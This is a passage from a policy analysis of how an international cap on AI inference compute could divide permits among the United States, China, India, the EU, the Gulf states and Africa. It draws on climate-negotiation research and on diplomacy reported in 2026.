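The United States would prefer grandfathering, which covers all its chips for free. The last rule also covers them and raises American permits from 72 units to 96 in ten years. If the new permits were divided only by population, the American total would reach only 79 units, or 75 if they were divided only by need, so Washington would want something in return. An equal blend would cost the United States $51 billion in the first year, and a division by GDP at market rates would cost it $69 billion. It could afford either, but Congress might not agree to pay. Convergence would be easy on the United States for a decade and then very hard on it. Dividing by GDP at PPP would give China more permits than the United States, and the per-capita and need rules would leave more than 90% of American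 chips without permits.

China does best under the per-capita and GDP rules, which would raise its share to between 16.6% and 19.7%. The blended rules would give it about 14%. Grandfathering and the two need rules would leave it at 10% or 11%, but they still score 1 because China's share has been falling and, at the growth rates assumed earlier, would be only 5.3% by 2028. Under any rule that gave China more permits than it had chips to use, it would want looser export controls.

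The European Union would push for either GDP rule because it has a large economy and few data centres. Counting GDP when dividing new permits would more than double its share in ten years. The other rules would leave it with 5.5% or less, and the two based on need would reduce its current share.

India could expect rapid growth without a treaty, since companies have already announced 5 gigawatts of data centres there. A freeze at 1% would therefore be far worse for India than staying out. The per-capita and need rules would give India about a fifth of the cap. India might accept rules that gave it 8% to 13%, especially if it could sell spare permits, but it would probably want guaranteed chips before accepting 3.5% or 6.9%.

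The right to buy permits matters more to the Gulf states than which rule is chosen. Even under the need formula, they would need few extra permits for their present chips. But their planned sites total 8.5 gigawatts, which would need about 14 million permits at today's efficiency. At $3,000 each, those permits would cost $42 billion a year. The GDP rules score a 2 because they would give the Gulf states more than they hold now.

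Sub-Saharan Africa has the weakest outside option, so it could gain from almost any rule except grandfathering. Allocation by GDP would give it 18 to 33 times what it holds today, but its allocation would still be so far below its share of population that its governments would probably also ask for funding. The blended rules would give it more, but until it had more data centres, most of the benefit would come from selling permits.

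No rule scores at least 2 with all six parties. Dividing the cap's growth according to output and population comes closest, though India and the Gulf states would still want something extra. If the cap were frozen, there would be no new permits to divide, so this rule would become grandfathering, and India and sub-Saharan Africa would have little reason to sign. Total scores would be a misleading way to rank the rules, because a rule that scores zero with the United States could fail whatever the others thought.

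### Do people support rules that cost them money?

Climate research suggests that officials tend to think the fairest rule is the one that costs their country least. In *On the Self-Interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2010) asked more than 200 people involved in climate policy around the world how strongly the United States, the European Union, Russia and the developing countries would support different rules for sharing the burden. Respondents largely expected each group to favor the rules that would cost it less. They were also more likely to credit their own region with good motives, such as a concern for fairness. The survey measured what insiders thought governments would support, so it is only indirect evidence of what governments believed.

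The public can be just as self-interested. In *A Fair Share* (2013), Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues asked Americans and Chinese to choose among four ways of dividing emission cuts. Each group favoured the rule that cost its own country the least. Americans preferred a rule based on current emissions and liked equal emissions per person least. Chinese respondents preferred a rule based on historical emissions and liked the one based on current emissions least.

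But *Is Fairness Blind?* (2011), by some of the same researchers, found that Swedes preferred equal emissions per person, although another rule would have been better for Sweden. The rules ranked in the same order whether the survey named the countries or labelled them A to D. Swedes had less at stake than Americans, whose emissions per person were much higher.

*Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a policy closer to a compute cap, a worldwide limit on carbon emissions. Companies would buy permits, and the revenue would give every adult in the world about $30 a month. Respondents learned what this would cost in their own country, which for the average American was about $85 a month. About three-quarters of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported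 it. The researchers also asked respondents to report only how many policies on a list they supported. They found no sign that people were exaggerating their support to look good.

Equal per-capita compute shares would cost Americans less than the carbon scheme, at about $25 a month per resident if permits cost $3,000 a year. If an auction replaced free permits, each person in the world would receive about $1.50 a month. On cost alone, the American public might accept equal compute shares more readily than the carbon scheme.

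Support for the carbon scheme may not carry over to inference permits. The carbon scheme's main selling point is that it helps the world's poorest people, whereas per-capita compute shares would also send China about $11 billion a year. Opponents could describe that as Americans paying a military rival for permission to use their own chips. People have had decades to form views on climate change, while hardly anyone has thought about inference permits. The survey also asked about a hypothetical policy before any campaign against it, and the American majority was small enough for a campaign to reverse.

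### What governments want in December 2026

None of the main governments has offered to limit its own inference. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted that some guardrails might be possible but wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". This is the position of someone who expects his country to do well without an agreement. His position would change if he came to think that winning the race was itself dangerous.

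Congress was unlikely to push Trump toward a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive on AI, and thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. According to Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Amodei himself conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit that both could verify.

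The two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents at a summit in Washington later in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped to set up risk warnings and compare ways of testing models (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”*, 2026).

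In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The agreements cover warnings and military conduct but don't limit how much compute either country may use, and the dispute over American chip controls remains unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

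Xi has meanwhile offered developing countries help with AI. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them, and reports Xi's pledge of 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that by November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement.

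In September Xi also proposed an open-source AI community for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (Raj, 2026) lists cooperation on language models and training programmes among the community's aims. In the same speech, Xi said countries should have equal standing whatever their size or wealth. That principle would fit an equal share for each state, but he didn't apply it to compute. Free models would make permits more useful to African countries, but those countries would still need chips to run the models.

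India used its AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi had said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that governing AI also means giving everyone access to it, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest.

In its 2024 strategy, the African Union calls for infrastructure, skills, research and international cooperation. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to binding regional rules. In it, the African Union treats the gap in access to AI as a risk but also warns that data centres could threaten water supplies, so African governments may not want to host as much compute as a per-capita share would allow. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African leaders proposed a $60 billion fund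 for AI on the continent, about a quarter of the cost of the chips for sub-Saharan Africa's full per-capita share.

The European Union has asked Washington for secure access to chips and is building more capacity of its own. Abecassis and colleagues report plans for five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it doesn't limit how many chips can run them.

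UN bodies have concentrated on advice and funding. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on governing AI. Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a fund of about $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries. If spent entirely on H100 chips, the fund would buy about 100,000, twice as many as sub-Saharan Africa is assumed to have today.

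These are demands for access. A government can want more chips, cheaper models and a bigger role in setting standards and still oppose any limit on what it may build later. India might see a cap as a way to get 17.8% of the world's permits, or as an attempt to stop it from growing just as its data centres arrive. Both views are reasonable, and which one India took would depend on the proposed rule.

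### A deal between two countries or among all of them

The United States and China hold 82 of today's 100 units, so a deal between them could cover most inference. They could then offer membership to all other countries, as they do in Plan A. A negotiation among all countries would take longer but would let those with little compute help write the rule.

An extension of the Nash example shows what a veto could be worth to India. Suppose a deal among the United States, China and India is worth 100, and without any deal they expect 60, 10 and 3. If all three must agree, each gets a third of the extra 27, and India ends up with 12. Now suppose the United States and China can reach a deal worth 95 by themselves. India's membership then adds only 5, which is 2 more than India would have had without a deal. If the other two bargain as one, India gets half of that 2 and ends up with 4, a third of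 what it would have received with a veto.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with two countries, the United States and the Soviet Union, which presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons still won changes, including firmer promises of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a vote after 25 years on whether to extend the treaty. Almost every country joined. India refused because the treaty let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and India later built its own.

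A compute deal that fixed each country's present share would invite the same complaint from India. The objections to the American limits on chip exports in 2025 suggest that even allies resent a ranking they did not help make.

Talks among all countries have tended to be slow. The main negotiations on the law of the sea ran from 1973 to 1982, the convention took effect in 1994, and the United States still hasn't ratified it. World compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a base year chosen at the start of such talks would be too outdated to use by the end.

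If each state had one vote, the outcome could also be odd. More than 150 of the 193 UN members each have less than 0.52% of the world's people. They would get more permits from an equal split among states than from a split by population, and they could outvote India, China and the United States together.

Governments could combine the two approaches by setting conditions for the treaty to take effect. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries with at least 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. A compute treaty could require ratification by countries that together have 75% of the world's compute and half of its people. The United States and China would meet the compute condition but have only 21% of the world's population. Adding India would bring the share to 39%, and adding sub-Saharan Africa as well would bring it to 55%.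 Countries with many people and few chips would then have bargaining power, but only if the United States and China accepted the population condition.

### Who decides when members disagree?

Members would need to revise the division of a cap as populations, economies and chips changed, so they would need a way to settle disputes. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A lacks one. The plan explains in detail how the United States and China would inspect each other's compute and how each could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed, but it has very little on how they would decide what to allow.

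The critic points to a case in the scenario where, in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both countries ban it. More generally, countries in the scenario ban whatever most nations consider unsafe, with each nation weighted by its bargaining power. The critic objects that countries sign agreements largely to replace this kind of contest with rules. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results from a plain test of strength.

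The critic doubts the gap is an accident, because a procedure that suited the United States would tend not to suit China. Two members that disagree have no majority to break the tie. If other countries had votes, neither power would want them to decide the outcome.

One of the plan's authors at the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation, even if nations had to improvise a solution to each dispute. The critic answered that governments would be less willing to join without the missing rules, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies in exchange for protection from an uncertain one.

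The reply is stronger for decisions about dangerous research, which nobody can predict in 2026, than for national shares. Governments can write a formula for shares in advance and specify the data it uses and the dates for revising it. Disputes over the data could go to arbitrators, as long as neither power could block their appointment. Without a formula, a rule based on bargaining power would probably leave shares close to present holdings.

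They also disagreed about who would want a deal. The critic put the American lead in models at about eight months and doubted that Beijing expected to lose the race. The author conceded that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but added that the United States would then have more. In the Nash example, that would give China a larger share.

Friedman proposes starting smaller, with crisis hotlines, notifications and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Concessions would be reversible, outsiders would help settle disputes, and members could withdraw after a notice period. He notes that a formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. His approach could build trust, but a permit system would have to come late in the process because it needs nearly complete counts of chips from the start.

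### What leverage do countries without much compute have?

Some of these countries make things the incumbents need. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, a Dutch company makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits on them, and South Korean companies make much of the memory they use. Friedman expects these countries to demand technology, security guarantees and exemptions in return for cooperating. They could also insist on larger shares, but Taiwan and South Korea rely on American protection, so they would find it hard to hold out for long.

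Countries with land and electricity can offer or refuse data centre sites. They could also stay outside the treaty and let companies build there without permits. One gigawatt of data centres outside the cap would add about 3% to the world total, so members would have good reason to bring the host country in. Poor countries used similar leverage to obtain a fund under the ozone treaty. But members of a compute treaty could instead refuse to sell chips to countries that stay out. This threat would be convincing only if the United States, its allies and China all enforced the ban.

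India and the European Union can also press for a fair division by taxing or restricting AI services from countries that reject it. American companies would lose customers if the United States rejected it. A single African country could apply little pressure this way, but African governments could negotiate as a bloc through the African Union, which has 55 members.

Even if they negotiated as a bloc, the poorest countries might get an offer of services instead of large shares. Chips for a shared pool covering basic services across sub-Saharan Africa would have a one-time cost of about $10 billion, while equal per-capita shares could cost the United States $102 billion a year. The US government would find the pool much easier to accept. African governments would have to choose between accepting it and holding out for permits they could sell for around $23 billion a year.
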